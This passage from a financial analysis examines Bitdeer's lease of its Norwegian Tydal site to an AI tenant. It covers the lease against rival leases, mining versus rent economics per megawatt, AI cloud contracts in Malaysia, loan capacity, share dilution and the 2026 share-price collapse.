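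Keeping full ownership of the site is less unusual than Bitdeer's announcement suggests. Cipher also planned to keep all of Barber Lake, even though it gave warrants to a guarantor. TeraWulf shared Abernathy with a partner and agreed in 2026 to sell its half for about $530 million. Bitdeer gave no warrants to a guarantor, but it could still sell shares to pay for construction.

### Firm years and the tenant's strength

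Tydal's lease commits its tenant less firmly than Beacon Point's. According to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Lands $9.8 Billion, 15-Year Lease*, the Beacon Point tenant cannot end the contract for convenience and must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. All of Hut 8's $9.8 billion is firm, compared with 57 percent of Tydal's $4.7 billion.

Ten firm years are normal by the standard of the original Fluidstack leases, but Bitdeer presented its lease differently. Cipher announced $3 billion for ten years and put the extensions in a separate figure of $7 billion. If Bitdeer had done the same, it would have announced a $2.7 billion lease with a potential value of $8.0 billion. However, Volta's lease continues after year ten unless Volta acts to end it, which gives Bitdeer a small advantage over a landlord whose tenant has to choose to extend.

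In November 2026 Cipher announced that its Barber Lake lease now ran for 20 years, longer than Tydal's 16, and was worth $9.1 billion, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). If the capacity is still the 207 IT megawatts of the two 2025 contracts, the new total implies a starting rent of about $136, almost exactly the combined rate of those contracts. Cipher thus appears to have doubled the firm term without cutting the price, and Bitdeer could hope for something similar if Volta's business goes well.

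The closest comparison is TeraWulf's lease of Justified, signed at about the same time as Tydal's with Anthropic, which will also use Tydal, according to press reports. Anthropic leased Justified directly for 20 years, and Google guaranteed Anthropic's leases in November, as Moadel (2026) reported in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*. Bitdeer has a firm commitment of ten years from Volta, an intermediary whose own customer has signed for six. If the two rents cover the same services, Bitdeer receives about $13 more per kilowatt per month, or $19 million a year. That is little compensation for the difference in tenants, and TeraWulf would clearly have the better lease if Tydal weren't opening early and didn't have a low building cost.

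## Where the lease fits in Bitdeer's mining, chip and AI cloud businesses

Bitdeer gave up 175 megawatts of mining capacity at Tydal to make room for Volta, but its overall mining business was growing fast when it signed the lease. Miners measure computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses at a valid answer each second. Bitdeer's own data centers ran at 73.0 EH/s on about 243,000 machines at the end of June 2026, up from 16.5 EH/s a year earlier. By the end of September they ran at 82.3 EH/s, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier* (2026).

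Bitdeer produced 2,694 bitcoin in the second quarter and 3,855 in the third, including co-mining. The third-quarter figure is around 9 percent of all bitcoin issued that quarter. Output fell from 294.2 bitcoin in the week ending October 16 to 265.5 in the week ending October 30. Bitdeer sells almost everything it mines, and EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Sells 265.5 Bitcoin as Weekly Mining Output Declines* (2026) put its own holdings at zero by the end of October. The company therefore depends on the current bitcoin price to pay its bills and has no coins that would gain value if the price rose later.

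### Where the money comes from

Bitdeer's four main lines of business are mining, SEALMINER machines, the AI cloud and colocation. Colocation had no revenue in either quarter because Tydal had not opened. The last line of the table is mostly hosting, in which Bitdeer houses and powers customers' mining machines. The third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes.

| Millions of dollars | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Gross profit or loss, Q2 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 |
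|---|---|---|---|
| Mining at Bitdeer's own sites | 168.4 | −2.7 | 217.5 |
| Co-mining at other companies' sites | 25.0 | −3.9 | 59.9 |
| AI cloud | 14.0 | −2.3 | 20.4 |
| Colocation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SEALMINER sales, hosting and other | 21.4 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| **Total** | **228.8** | **−8.5** | **320.7** |

Bitdeer's co-mining more than doubled in a quarter, and the company now pays others to house tens of thousands of its mining machines. It has also cleared its own halls at Tydal to make room for another company's computers. This makes sense only if an AI tenant pays much more for the space than Bitdeer could earn by mining there.

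Bitdeer's sales of its SEALMINER mining machines fell to $0.4 million in the second quarter from $69.5 million a year earlier. It still makes the machines but now keeps nearly all of them. That quarter, it moved $613 million of chips, parts and finished machines from inventory into the equipment it uses itself. Its newest series, the A4, launched in April and uses as little as 9.45 joules per terahash, or trillion guesses (Bitdeer, 2026). Bitdeer's machines averaged 15.8 joules per terahash in the second quarter.

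Sandmark's *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line* (2026) explained why this growth produced so little profit. When Bitdeer keeps a machine instead of selling it for a one-time payment, depreciation adds to its costs for years. The company's depreciation and amortization rose from $22.8 million to $107.7 million in a year. Bitdeer replied that this expense involves no cash and that its underlying cash margins were healthy, but it gave no figure for them. The argument has some force because the company has already paid for the machines, but they wear out and become obsolete, and a miner that doesn't replace them soon falls behind its rivals.

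Bitdeer's gross loss shrank from $39.0 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $8.5 million in the second, and the company made a gross profit of $10.8 million in the third. Chief financial officer Michael Potter credited the early improvement partly to a seasonal fall of about 15 percent in power costs. The net loss widened again in the third quarter, from $92.3 million to $125.5 million.

Hosting is Bitdeer's closest existing business to colocation, and it earns very little. It brought in $15.6 million in the second quarter, with a gross profit of about $1.3 million, and the number of hosted machines had fallen from 86,000 to 46,000 in a year. The profit at Tydal comes from having a tenant in a richer industry. Bitdeer would gain little by renting the same halls to another miner, which could not pay more in rent than its machines earn.

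### One megawatt, used two ways

At 15.8 joules per terahash, one megawatt, which is a million joules a second, runs

1,000,000 / 15.8 = 63,300 terahashes per second

or 63.3 petahashes per second (PH/s). Miners express their income as hashprice, the amount that one PH/s earns in a day. It rises with the bitcoin price and falls as other miners add machines. Bitdeer's average hashprice follows from its results. Jones (2026), in *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens*, gave an average of 79.6 EH/s for self-mining in the third quarter. Revenue of $217.5 million over 92 days then works out at $29.70 per PH/s per day, up from $26.60 in the second quarter. At the higher figure, a megawatt brings in

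63.3 × $29.70 × 365 = $686,000 a year

The table compares that with a megawatt of Volta's halls. It uses gross megawatts for both and assumes a mine needs almost no power for cooling, which makes mining look slightly better than it is. Electricity is priced at Bitdeer's average of $44 per megawatt-hour, and the other mining costs are at second-quarter rates. The depreciation figure for Tydal assumes the halls cost $800 million and last 16 years.

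| Thousands of dollars per gross megawatt per year | Bitcoin mining | Volta's halls, first full year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 686 | 1,744 |
| Electricity | −385 | Volta pays |
| Other direct costs | −24 | −173 |
| **Left before depreciation** | **277** | **1,571** |
| Depreciation | −291 | −376 |
| **Left after depreciation** | **−14** | **1,195** |

The mining result is too close to zero to show whether mining would make or lose money. The calculation includes the cost of electricity around the clock, but Bitdeer's power bill for self-mining in the second quarter was about a fifth lower than round-the-clock use would imply. Bitdeer may have switched machines off when power was expensive, or its machines may be more efficient than the published average. With a power bill a fifth lower, the megawatt would earn about $63,000 a year from mining after depreciation, a twentieth of what it earns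 at Tydal.

Mining income also varies much more than rent. A $1 rise in hashprice adds about $23,000 a year per megawatt, while a $1 rise in the price of a megawatt-hour reduces income by $8,760. The next table shows mining income after depreciation for a range of hashprices and electricity prices.

| Hashprice, dollars per PH/s per day | Power at $30 per megawatt-hour | Power at $44 | Power at $60 |
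|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −$115,000 | −$238,000 | −$378,000 |
| 30 | $116,000 | −$7,000 | −$147,000 |
| 40 | $347,000 | $224,000 | $84,000 |
| 60 | $809,000 | $686,000 | $546,000 |

In the worst case shown, with hashprice at $20 and power at $60, the machines would earn less than their electricity cost. Bitdeer would switch them off and lose about $300,000, mostly from depreciation.

None of these cases comes near the $1.2 million from Volta's halls. Mining would match it only if hashprice reached about $82 at Bitdeer's current power cost, or $65 if electricity were free. Bitdeer earned roughly $72,000 per coin in the third quarter, so a hashprice of $82 would require a bitcoin price of about $200,000 if the network stayed the same size. But at that price miners everywhere would add machines and the network would grow, which would push hashprice down again.

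Better machines would narrow the gap somewhat. A megawatt of the most efficient A4 machines would produce 106 PH/s and bring in about $1.15 million a year. That is still a third less than Volta's rent per megawatt, and Bitdeer would have to pay for the power and the machines from that revenue.

Converting the site requires spending that continued mining would not. As of August, Bitdeer still had to spend about $500 million on Volta's halls, or $3.8 million per gross megawatt. Before depreciation, the lease brings in roughly $1.3 million more per megawatt each year than mining, so the extra income would repay that spending in about three years. Bitdeer gives up the higher mining profits those megawatts could earn if bitcoin's price soared, but it still has most of its mines, which would benefit.

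### The AI cloud's bigger contracts

The AI cloud is still small. At the end of September it had 4,328 GPUs, and its current orders were worth about $86 million a year, the same as a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026). The backlog, which is the revenue Bitdeer expects from signed commitments over their remaining terms, rose to $2.9 billion from about $0.9 billion in August.

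Most of the backlog comes from two Malaysian sites that had not opened. On August 19, Bitdeer (2026) announced a five-year contract worth about $400 million for half of A102, a 9.5-megawatt site. It expects to start earning revenue there in the first quarter of 2027. The larger site is A201 in Johor Bahru, the building Bitdeer is renting for ten years. By late September, customers had committed to more than 70 percent of its 21.7 megawatts, and Bitdeer expected more than $1.7 billion from them over five years. Bitdeer plans to have the building ready in January 2027 and fully running in April.

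These contracts bring in far more per megawatt than the Tydal lease. A102's brings in about $17 million a year per contracted megawatt and A201's about $22 million, while Volta's first-year rent is $1.9 million per IT megawatt. But Bitdeer has to supply the chips in Malaysia, and they are by far the most expensive part. Volta's $3.7 billion chip loan equals about $31 million per IT megawatt at Tydal. The cost in Johor Bahru may differ because the chips there will be NVIDIA's GB300, the generation before Rubin.

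The profitability of Bitdeer's AI cloud business depends heavily on chip prices and rental prices. A201 is to hold 128 cabinets with 72 GPUs each, and its contracts imply about $6 per GPU-hour, while Bitdeer's existing GPUs earn about $2.40. If the chips at A201 cost $31 million per megawatt and last five years, and rent and electricity cost what they do at Tydal, each megawatt would cost about $8.4 million a year. The contracts would leave $14 million per megawatt a year for staff, interest and profit. If the new chips earned only what Bitdeer's existing ones do, they would bring in $8.4 million per megawatt, just enough to cover the chips, rent and electricity.

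That lower price is a reasonable guide to how prices can fall as chips age, since the existing fleet probably contains older models. During the five-year contracts, the customers bear the risk of falling prices as long as they pay. After that, Bitdeer bears it, with old GPUs and five more years of rent to pay in Johor Bahru. Bitdeer's position in Malaysia is much like Volta's at Tydal, since both have leases that outlast their customer contracts.

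Bitdeer reduces the risk by asking customers to pay in advance. It tries to get prepayments that cover more than half of the capital cost, which helps protect it if a customer later defaults. But prepayments are part of the contract's value, so Bitdeer receives less cash later, when it still has to run the site. Its policy is also to build data center capacity ahead of demand but buy GPUs only against signed contracts. If a hall went unsold, Bitdeer would therefore still bear the rent or construction costs, but it would not have bought GPUs that sit idle.

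Bitdeer has yet to show that its AI cloud business can make money. In the second quarter, the business had a margin of 12 percent before depreciation, compared with the 90 percent that Bitdeer expects at Tydal. The company attributed the costs before depreciation partly to AI cloud service fees. Larger sites should spread the fixed costs over more revenue, though the results so far don't show how much.

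Bitdeer is aiming for 350 megawatts of AI cloud capacity by the first quarter of 2028 and reported in November that it had secured 332 IT megawatts. The sites it marked in July for possible AI cloud use total about 263 megawatts, including Molde and the two reserve halls at Tydal but excluding Rockdale in Texas and Weathersfield in Ohio, which is not due to have power until late 2028. The rest of the 332 megawatts presumably comes from Rockdale or from newer leases.

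Filling 332 megawatts at Volta's chip cost per megawatt would take about $10 billion, three times Bitdeer's total assets at the end of June. Even if customers prepaid half, Bitdeer would still need about $5 billion. It lists operating cash flow as one source of funding, but its operations used $158.5 million of cash in the second quarter. Bitdeer will probably reach the target late or only in part unless lenders finance nearly all of the rest against its contracts.

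### Which site could be the next Tydal

Bitdeer has nearly three gigawatts of electrical capacity in operation or in development, so even a few more leases like Volta's would change the company. The table lists the main North American candidates for such leases and their status at the end of July 2026.

| Site | Megawatts | Planned use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, Texas | 563 online, 179 planned | Mining now, colocation or AI cloud later | Bitdeer is evaluating a move to AI |
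| Clarington, Ohio | 570 | Colocation or mining | Lawsuit, no opening date |
| Massillon, Ohio | 174 online, 47 to come | Mining | Late equipment and repairs after a fire |
| Fox Creek, Alberta | 101 | Mining, with a design that could also suit AI | Gas power plant under construction, due in late 2027 |
| Weathersfield, Ohio | 300 | Colocation or AI cloud | Power due in late 2028 |

Rockdale looks most like Tydal did a year earlier because it is a working mine with power already connected. A lease there would pay less per gross megawatt than Tydal's. A typical starting rent among Bitdeer's rivals is $130 per IT kilowatt per month, and the Texas heat means Barber Lake needs 1.45 gross megawatts for every IT megawatt. If Rockdale matched both figures, Bitdeer would collect about $1.1 million a year per gross megawatt. After costs like Cipher's, it would keep roughly $900,000, more than three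 times what mining leaves before depreciation.

Rockdale's size makes it hard to convert. At $10 million per IT megawatt, the middle of Cipher's estimate for Barber Lake, converting all 563 megawatts would cost about $3.9 billion, more than Bitdeer's total assets. The site also accounts for nearly two fifths of the capacity at Bitdeer's working mines. Bitdeer is much more likely to convert it in stages, using mining income to pay part of the bills while builders work on the first halls. The planned 179 megawatts might be the easiest place to start, because Bitdeer would not have to remove a mine first.

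Clarington is slightly larger than Rockdale's existing mine and would be worth a great deal to an AI tenant if it had a date for its power. In August 2025, Bitdeer (2025) reported that it was in advanced negotiations with a development partner about using the site for AI. A year later it had announced no deal, and a neighboring company, American Heavy Plate Solutions, was suing. Bitdeer says the neighbor is under the influence of MHR, a New York private equity firm. Potter told investors in August that the court had refused to dismiss the case and that it had moved to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence. Tenants are paying extra for early delivery, but Bitdeer cannot promise a date while the case continues.

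Massillon has power but no announced AI plan. A fire damaged two of its buildings, totaling 26 megawatts, and Bitdeer chose to rebuild them for mining. It recovered much of the cost through a supplier's insurance. Another 21 megawatts was waiting for electrical components. Massillon will probably go on mining for some years, since Bitdeer would have had little reason to rebuild the mining halls if it expected to convert the site soon.

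At Fox Creek, Bitdeer has to build the power supply as well as the data center. It broke ground on an on-site gas plant in June 2026 and expects power in the fourth quarter of 2027. One plant is enough for a mine, but an AI tenant would want spare generators or a second power source in case part of the plant failed, which would add to the cost. The tenant might also have to accept power bills that rise and fall with gas prices.

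Bitdeer's conversions of two smaller American sites have run into delays. It planned to use its 86-megawatt site in Knoxville, Tennessee, for its AI cloud, then redesigned the whole project for larger customers and moved completion to the third quarter of 2027. At Wenatchee, in Washington state, it has already removed the 13-megawatt mine, so the site earns nothing until it reopens. Bitdeer has no opening date for it, partly because it wants to change the design again to suit NVIDIA's latest GPUs.

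Rockdale is the best prospect for a second large lease, and Clarington could overtake it if the lawsuit ends soon. Neither is likely to match Tydal's return on construction spending. The Norwegian site had a cool climate, a budget small enough for Bitdeer to start alone, and a tenant in a great hurry.

### Replacement or addition

In August 2025, Bitdeer described itself as a technology company "for Bitcoin mining". By November 2026, its company profile in Investing News Network's *Bitdeer Technologies Group (NASDAQ:BTDR) Stock Price, News & Quote* (2026) listed "AI neocloud services" first and bitcoin mining second. A neocloud is a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs.

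Bitdeer's spending had changed less. It invested $266 million in the second quarter, including $150 million in SEALMINER machines for its own use. The other $116 million covered data center construction, GPUs, and tariffs and freight for more mining machines. Core Scientific, by contrast, plans to end its own mining by December 31, 2026.

Sandmark argued that AI is displacing mining at Bitdeer, citing the sites in Wenatchee, Rockdale and Molde. Of the 1,752 megawatts that Bitdeer counted as online in July, only 824 megawatts, or 47 percent, were still reserved for mining, at the sites in Bhutan, Ethiopia and Massillon. On the August call, Potter described mining as a way of "ensuring our power assets remain productive and secured" until an AI data center is ready.

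Each account is right about a different period. Through the autumn of 2026, AI added to a mining business that was still growing. At individual sites it replaces mining, and Bitdeer has good reason to allow this because a megawatt earns more from AI. The mines in Bhutan and Ethiopia are the most likely to survive. They have a combined 650 megawatts, and Bitdeer had announced no AI plans for either country. When Bitdeer converts a site elsewhere to AI, it can also move the mining machines to those two countries or into other companies' buildings.

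The lease alone will not make Bitdeer mainly an AI company. The next table starts with annualized third-quarter revenue, then adds the first full year of rent from Volta, and then what Bitdeer expects the two Malaysian contracts to earn.

| Billions of dollars a year | Third quarter of 2026, annualized | With the Tydal lease | With the lease and the Malaysian contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, including co-mining | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
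| AI cloud | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Tydal rent and service fees | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Total** | **1.28** | **1.51** | **1.93** |

With both phases running, the lease would bring in about 15 percent of revenue, and mining's share would fall from 86 to 73 percent. Under US accounting rules, which spread the rent evenly over the term, the lease's share would be 17 to 19 percent. If hashprice fell to $20, mining revenue would shrink and the lease's share would be about 20 percent. At $40, it would be 12 percent.

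If the Malaysian contracts are fulfilled, the AI cloud will bring in more than twice as much revenue as the lease, and mining's share of revenue will drop to 57 percent. The lease would still matter more to Bitdeer's profit than its revenue suggests. Until the new AI cloud sites open, the lease would produce nearly four fifths of gross profit from 15 percent of revenue, if the rest of the company stays at its third-quarter level.

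## Paying for construction, and what happened to the shares

Bitdeer has to finish Volta's halls before it can collect any rent, and in August it still had to spend about $500 million on them, or $4.0 million per IT megawatt. At the same cost per megawatt, the two reserve halls would cost roughly another $170 million, excluding chips.

Both of Volta's phases are due by the end of March 2027, so Bitdeer has about eight months to spend the $500 million, or nearly $190 million a quarter if spread evenly. Its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026, excluding SEALMINER production, was $116 million.

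Bitdeer plans to borrow more than Tydal needs. In August it wrote that it expected the loan to produce "significant excess capital" for other AI projects and had engaged leading financial institutions to arrange the loan. This would presumably be project debt, which a borrower secures on one site and repays from that site's income. Project lenders care mostly about the lease, so this kind of debt suits a company whose mining business loses money.

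### How large a loan the lease could support

Lenders decide how much to lend a project by comparing its site's yearly income with the interest and principal due that year. They call this ratio debt service cover. At a cover of 1.3, the site earns $1.30 for every dollar due that year, so its income could fall by 23 percent before the borrower ran short.

Bitdeer has not published the terms it is seeking, so the following is only an example. It takes the first full year's NOI of $209 million, a cover of 1.3, and equal yearly payments over ten years at 8 percent interest. The most the site could pay each year is

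$209 million / 1.3 = $161 million

and ten such payments repay a loan of

$161 million × (1 − 1.08^−10) / 0.08 = $1.08 billion

That is about $580 million more than the remaining construction cost, which supports Bitdeer's claim that the loan could help pay for other projects. Ten years is a natural term for the loan because Volta can leave the lease after ten years. A lender that let the payments grow with the rent could lend about $1.2 billion.

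Stricter terms would reduce the loan. The table changes one assumption at a time and then all four together.

| Terms | Loan the lease supports |
|---|---|
| The example above | $1.08 billion |
| Cover of 1.5 instead of 1.3 | $0.93 billion |
| Interest of 11 percent instead of 8 | $0.95 billion |
| NOI margin of 80 percent instead of 90 | $0.96 billion |
| Repayment in 6 years instead of 10 | $0.74 billion |
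| All four changes | $0.52 billion |

The repayment period matters most. A lender might insist on six years because Volta's own customer has signed for only six. Even on the harshest terms, the loan would just about pay for the rest of Volta's halls, but Bitdeer would need good terms to have money left for other projects.

Lenders often set a second limit, a maximum share of the project's cost. If Tydal costs $800 million, as assumed earlier, an 80 percent limit would cap the loan at $640 million, however strong the lease. Bitdeer would then have only $140 million left over. To borrow $1 billion or more, it needs lenders who will base the loan on the value of the finished, leased site. Those lenders would also want the site finished before they lend, or would at least release the money in stages as the halls pass their tests.

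A large loan would also use up most of the lease's income. In the example, $161 million of the first year's $209 million would go to the lender, leaving Bitdeer $48 million. Rent increases would raise the remainder to about $112 million by year ten. Bitdeer would give up most of its income from Tydal until 2036 for money it could invest now. That would be worthwhile if the next project earned close to what Tydal should, but not if the money went to cover mining losses.

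### Whether the loan has closed

Bitdeer had apparently not completed the loan by late November. Accounts of the third-quarter results, published on November 10, do not mention it, though it would have been the biggest financial news about Tydal since the lease. A large loan before the end of September would also have shown up in the company's cash, but cash, including restricted cash, fell from $496.3 million at the end of June to $213.7 million at the end of September, according to Griffin's *Bitdeer (NASDAQ: BTDR) revenue jumps 89% but gross margin falls and net loss widens* (2026).

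The interest rate is therefore unknown. The nearest guide is Volta's October loans, at about 11 percent. Bitdeer should be able to borrow at a lower rate, because it can offer a building with a grid connection as security, while Volta's lenders have chips that lose value every year. The $1.3 billion in letters of credit backing Volta's rent would also exceed the entire loan in the example. But lenders had become wary of data center debt by October, and an 8 percent rate probably looked more realistic in August than three months later.

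Meanwhile Bitdeer has to pay its builders from other money. If it spent the $500 million evenly from August to March, it still had about $375 million to pay at the end of September and held $213.7 million in cash. Some contractors will have agreed to wait for payment, which spreads the cost a little. Operations could also contribute. Adjusted EBITDA, the company's measure of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and various other items, was $69.6 million in the third quarter. After about $32 million of interest, that leaves less than $40 million a quarter, and Bitdeer also has to buy mining machines and GPUs. It almost certainly needs outside money to finish the second phase on time.

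### Debts that come due first

Bitdeer's borrowings at the end of June came to $1.84 billion. The amounts below are from its second-quarter balance sheet.

| Borrowings on June 30, 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Long-term borrowings, probably mostly convertible notes | 1,182.5 |
| Related-party loans due after June 2027 | 142.1 |
| Related-party loans due by June 2027 | 491.0 |
| Other borrowings due by June 2027 | 26.1 |
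| **Total** | **1,841.7** |

A convertible note is a loan that its holder can exchange for shares at a set price. Companies pay less interest on these notes because the holder gains if the shares rise. When the share price falls far below the set price, holders don't exchange their notes, and the company has to repay the loan in cash or replace it with a new one. Bitdeer's notes are probably in that position after the fall in its share price.

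The more urgent debt is the $491.0 million Bitdeer owes to a related party, a lender with close ties to the company that is not named in its results. The portion due within a year had grown from $275.0 million at the end of 2025. Including other short-term borrowings, Bitdeer had $517 million to repay or renew by June 2027, more than all its cash even before the third quarter. A lender with close ties may well extend the loan and would have little to gain from forcing a default, but Bitdeer then depends on that lender's goodwill.

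A fall in bitcoin's price partly helps Bitdeer, because some of its related-party debt is in digital assets and the dollar value of that debt drops with their price. Bitdeer gained $23.8 million this way in the first half of the year, but lost $16.3 million on digital assets a related party owes it. By the end of October, the company had no bitcoin of its own left to sell.

### What selling shares costs the owners

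Bitdeer has relied heavily on selling new shares. In the second quarter it raised $517.3 million from borrowing and share sales, including $457 million from shares. In August it set up a new at-the-market program, which lets it sell up to $1 billion of new shares gradually at the going market price.

Bitdeer's Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, increased from 191.2 million at the end of 2025 to 227.4 million at the end of June 2026, while its Class V shares stayed at 44.4 million. An investor who owned 1 percent of the company in December and kept the same number of shares was diluted to 0.87 percent. Dilution does not automatically make existing owners poorer, because the company receives the money from selling the new shares. Existing owners lose if the company sells the shares for less than they are worth or spends the proceeds badly.

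Bitdeer appears to have sold the second-quarter shares for roughly $12 each. It then almost stopped selling, and by the end of September it had 231.8 million Class A shares, only 4.4 million more than in June. Even if all of those came from the new program, they would have raised about $45 million at that summer's prices. Bitdeer mostly used the cash it already had in the third quarter and kept the program for later.

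Waiting proved expensive. The table shows how many shares Bitdeer would have to sell to raise the full $1 billion at three prices from the following months, starting from the 276.2 million shares of both classes outstanding in September. It assumes that the sales would not push the price down, so it probably understates the number of shares needed.

| Share price | New shares needed for $1 billion | What an owner of 1 percent would have left |
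|---|---|---|
| $12.24 (morning of August 4) | 82 million | 0.77 percent |
| $9.63 (around August 20) | 104 million | 0.73 percent |
| $2.69 (November 25) | 372 million | 0.43 percent |

At the November price, the buyers of the new shares would own more than half the company.

The fall in Bitdeer's share price also changes whether a loan or a share sale is better for existing shareholders. Suppose Bitdeer had to raise the whole $500 million for Tydal. In the more favorable case estimated earlier, Volta's halls earn an operating profit of $138 million in their first full year. A loan at 8 percent would leave $98 million of that after $40 million in interest. If Bitdeer sold shares at the August price of $12.24 instead, the existing owners' part of the profit would be about $120 million, which made shares a reasonable way to pay for construction. At the late November price of $2.69, their part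 would be about $83 million and they would also give up 40 percent of every other Bitdeer business, which made selling shares very costly. This comparison covers only the first year, and the loan would still have to be repaid.

### The share price from June to November

Bitdeer's shares traded much higher a year before these events, closing at $21.99 on November 7, 2025. Reuters (2025) counted 13 analysts who recommended buying the shares and none who recommended holding or selling, with a median price target of $32.

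| Date | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2025 | $21.99 at the close | Shortly before that year's third-quarter results |
| June 29, 2026 | Down about 7 percent | Bitdeer announced a lease with no tenant, price or duration |
| August 3 | $11.37 at the close | The day before it published the terms |
| August 4 | $12.24 in the morning, up 8 percent | The terms came out |
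| Around August 20 | $9.63 | Second-quarter results and the $1 billion share program |
| October 14 | Down 13.85 percent during trading | No known news about Bitdeer |
| Late October | About $7.60 | Calculated from the fall over the next month |
| November 25 | $2.69 on average | Tether bought shares |
| November 27 | About $2.93 in the morning | Tether disclosed the purchase |

The details Bitdeer left out may help explain why its shares fell in June. Investors already knew it had been negotiating over Tydal, and the contract it announced was conditional, with too little information for them to estimate its value. Bitdeer provided the missing figures in August. The Block reported that the shares rose 23 percent before the market opened on August 4, which would have put them near $14, and then gave up most of the gain.

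FinancialContent's *Bitdeer Technologies Group* (2026) lists a close of $11.37 the day before, so the rise to $12.24 added about $240 million to the company's value. That is small compared with the $4.7 billion headline figure. But investors had known since March that Bitdeer was converting the site for AI tenants, and since June that it had signed one, so much of the lease's value may already have been in the share price. They could also see the ten-year exit right and the $500 million still to be spent.

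The shares lost that gain within about two weeks. InTickers' *Bitdeer Technologies Group (BTDR) Stock Analysis*, dated August 20, gave a price of $9.63, 15 percent below the close before the terms came out. Bitdeer had reported a $92.3 million quarterly loss on August 10, and the new program allowed it to sell shares worth about a third of its market value at the start of the month. Investors who expect a company to sell that many shares have a good reason to sell first. InTickers still recommended buying and estimated a fair value of $22, while warning of persistent dilution. The timing suggests that the loss and the share program contributed to the fall, but it does not show how much each did.

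The decline steepened in October. wallstreetONLINE's *Bitdeer Technologies Group (A) Aktie unter Verkaufsdruck* (2026) recorded a 13.85 percent drop during trading on October 14, when the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies was down about 2 percent. The next day, banks completed Volta's loan on worse terms than they had first offered. Shareholders' worry about the loan could have contributed to the fall, but nobody has reported a link, and the cause is unknown.

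### Tether's purchase, and whether the shares had split

CoinLab's *Tether buys $10M more Bitdeer shares, stake now 17.9%* (2026) gives a price of $2.69 for Bitdeer shares, which had cost over $12 in August. The lower price looks at first like an error or the result of a share split, in which a company replaces each share with several new ones and the price falls in proportion without anyone losing money. Tether, a large Bitdeer shareholder, issues the world's largest stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold its value against the dollar.

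CoinLab took the numbers from Tether's amended Schedule 13D, a form large shareholders use to report their holdings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On November 25 Tether bought 12,240 shares at $2.65 and 3,703,703 at $2.693, a total of 3.72 million shares for $10.0 million. The larger purchase is exactly the number of whole shares $10 million buys at $2.70, so Tether may have given its broker a budget and a maximum price. CoinLab wrongly said Bitdeer's results had come out a week earlier rather than 17 days earlier, but its figures for the purchase are consistent with one another.

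The 76 percent fall in Bitdeer's share price since August 3 was a real loss of value, not the result of a share split. Tether held about 37.73 million shares before the purchase, the same number it had disclosed in June. A four-for-one split would have raised that to about 151 million. Bitdeer's loss per share provides a second check up to the end of September. A loss of $125.5 million at $0.46 a share implies about 273 million shares, in line with the balance sheet.

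After the purchase, Tether held 41.45 million shares, or 17.9 percent of Class A. CoinLab attributed the drop from 19.7 percent in the previous filing to Bitdeer's new shares. That is true over the whole year, but Tether's stake rose in November. The 19.7 percent matches the number of Class A shares at the end of 2025, whereas by the September count Tether owned 16.3 percent before the purchase. Including Class V shares, it owns about 15 percent of the company. The 17.9 and 15 percent figures would both be lower if Bitdeer had sold many new shares since September.

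The $10 million purchase is weak evidence about Tydal, because according to CoinLab the filing gives no reason for it, and the sum is small for Tether. In *Tether has about $4.8B in exposure to US stock markets*, Tomlin (2026) calculated from regulatory filings that Tether has about $4.8 billion in 13 US-listed companies. The shares Tether already owned had lost about $330 million in value since August 3.

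### Why the shares fell so far

Much of the autumn decline was sector-wide. On November 20 the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.6 percent, and shares of companies that build or rent out AI data centers fell much more. IREN, Applied Digital, Cipher and the bitcoin miner MARA fell 16 to 19 percent, and CoreWeave fell 12 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Breaks to a New Yearly Low at $5.44* (2026). Cipher, MARA and CoreWeave had all set their previous lows for the year on November 5, before Bitdeer published its results.

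Cipher is the most useful comparison because its shares fell 80 percent from their peak even though it had a tenant for 20 years and a guarantee from Google, in some ways a better position than Bitdeer's. Bitdeer's shares fell 88 percent from November 7, 2025 to November 25, 2026. The two declines cover different dates, so the eight-point difference means little, but both show that a good lease did not protect a landlord's shares that autumn.

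The price of bitcoin fell at the same time, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Tomlin's article displayed a bitcoin price of $74,254 on November 11, and CoinLab's displayed $59,672 on November 27, a drop of 20 percent. On November 20, shares of Applied Digital, which develops AI data centers, fell about as much as those of the miner MARA, although miners might be expected to fall further than pure AI companies when bitcoin drops.

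Bitdeer earned roughly $72,000 per coin in the third quarter. At a bitcoin price of $59,672, the same output would bring in about $47 million less per quarter, while electricity and hosting bills would barely change. Adjusted EBITDA would fall from $69.6 million to about $22 million, less than Bitdeer's quarterly interest. Other miners might switch off their machines and leave Bitdeer a larger share of the coins, but that would take time.

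Debt magnifies any fall in the value of the business, because lenders' claims stay the same and shareholders take the loss. On August 3 Bitdeer's shares were worth about $3.1 billion. After adding its mid-year debt and subtracting its cash, the whole business was worth about $4.4 billion. The same calculation for November 25, using September's cash and the same debt, gives about $2.4 billion. The business had lost 47 percent of its value, while the shares had lost 76 percent.

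By then Bitdeer's shares were worth about $740 million in total. The first ten years of net operating income from Volta, discounted at 10 percent a year, are worth about $1.4 billion, or $940 million after subtracting the remaining construction cost. The lease alone thus looks worth more than all the shares, but this doesn't prove that they were cheap. Shareholders receive only what remains after $1.8 billion of debt, and a buyer in November had to consider whether Bitdeer could finish the halls without selling shares at a very low price.

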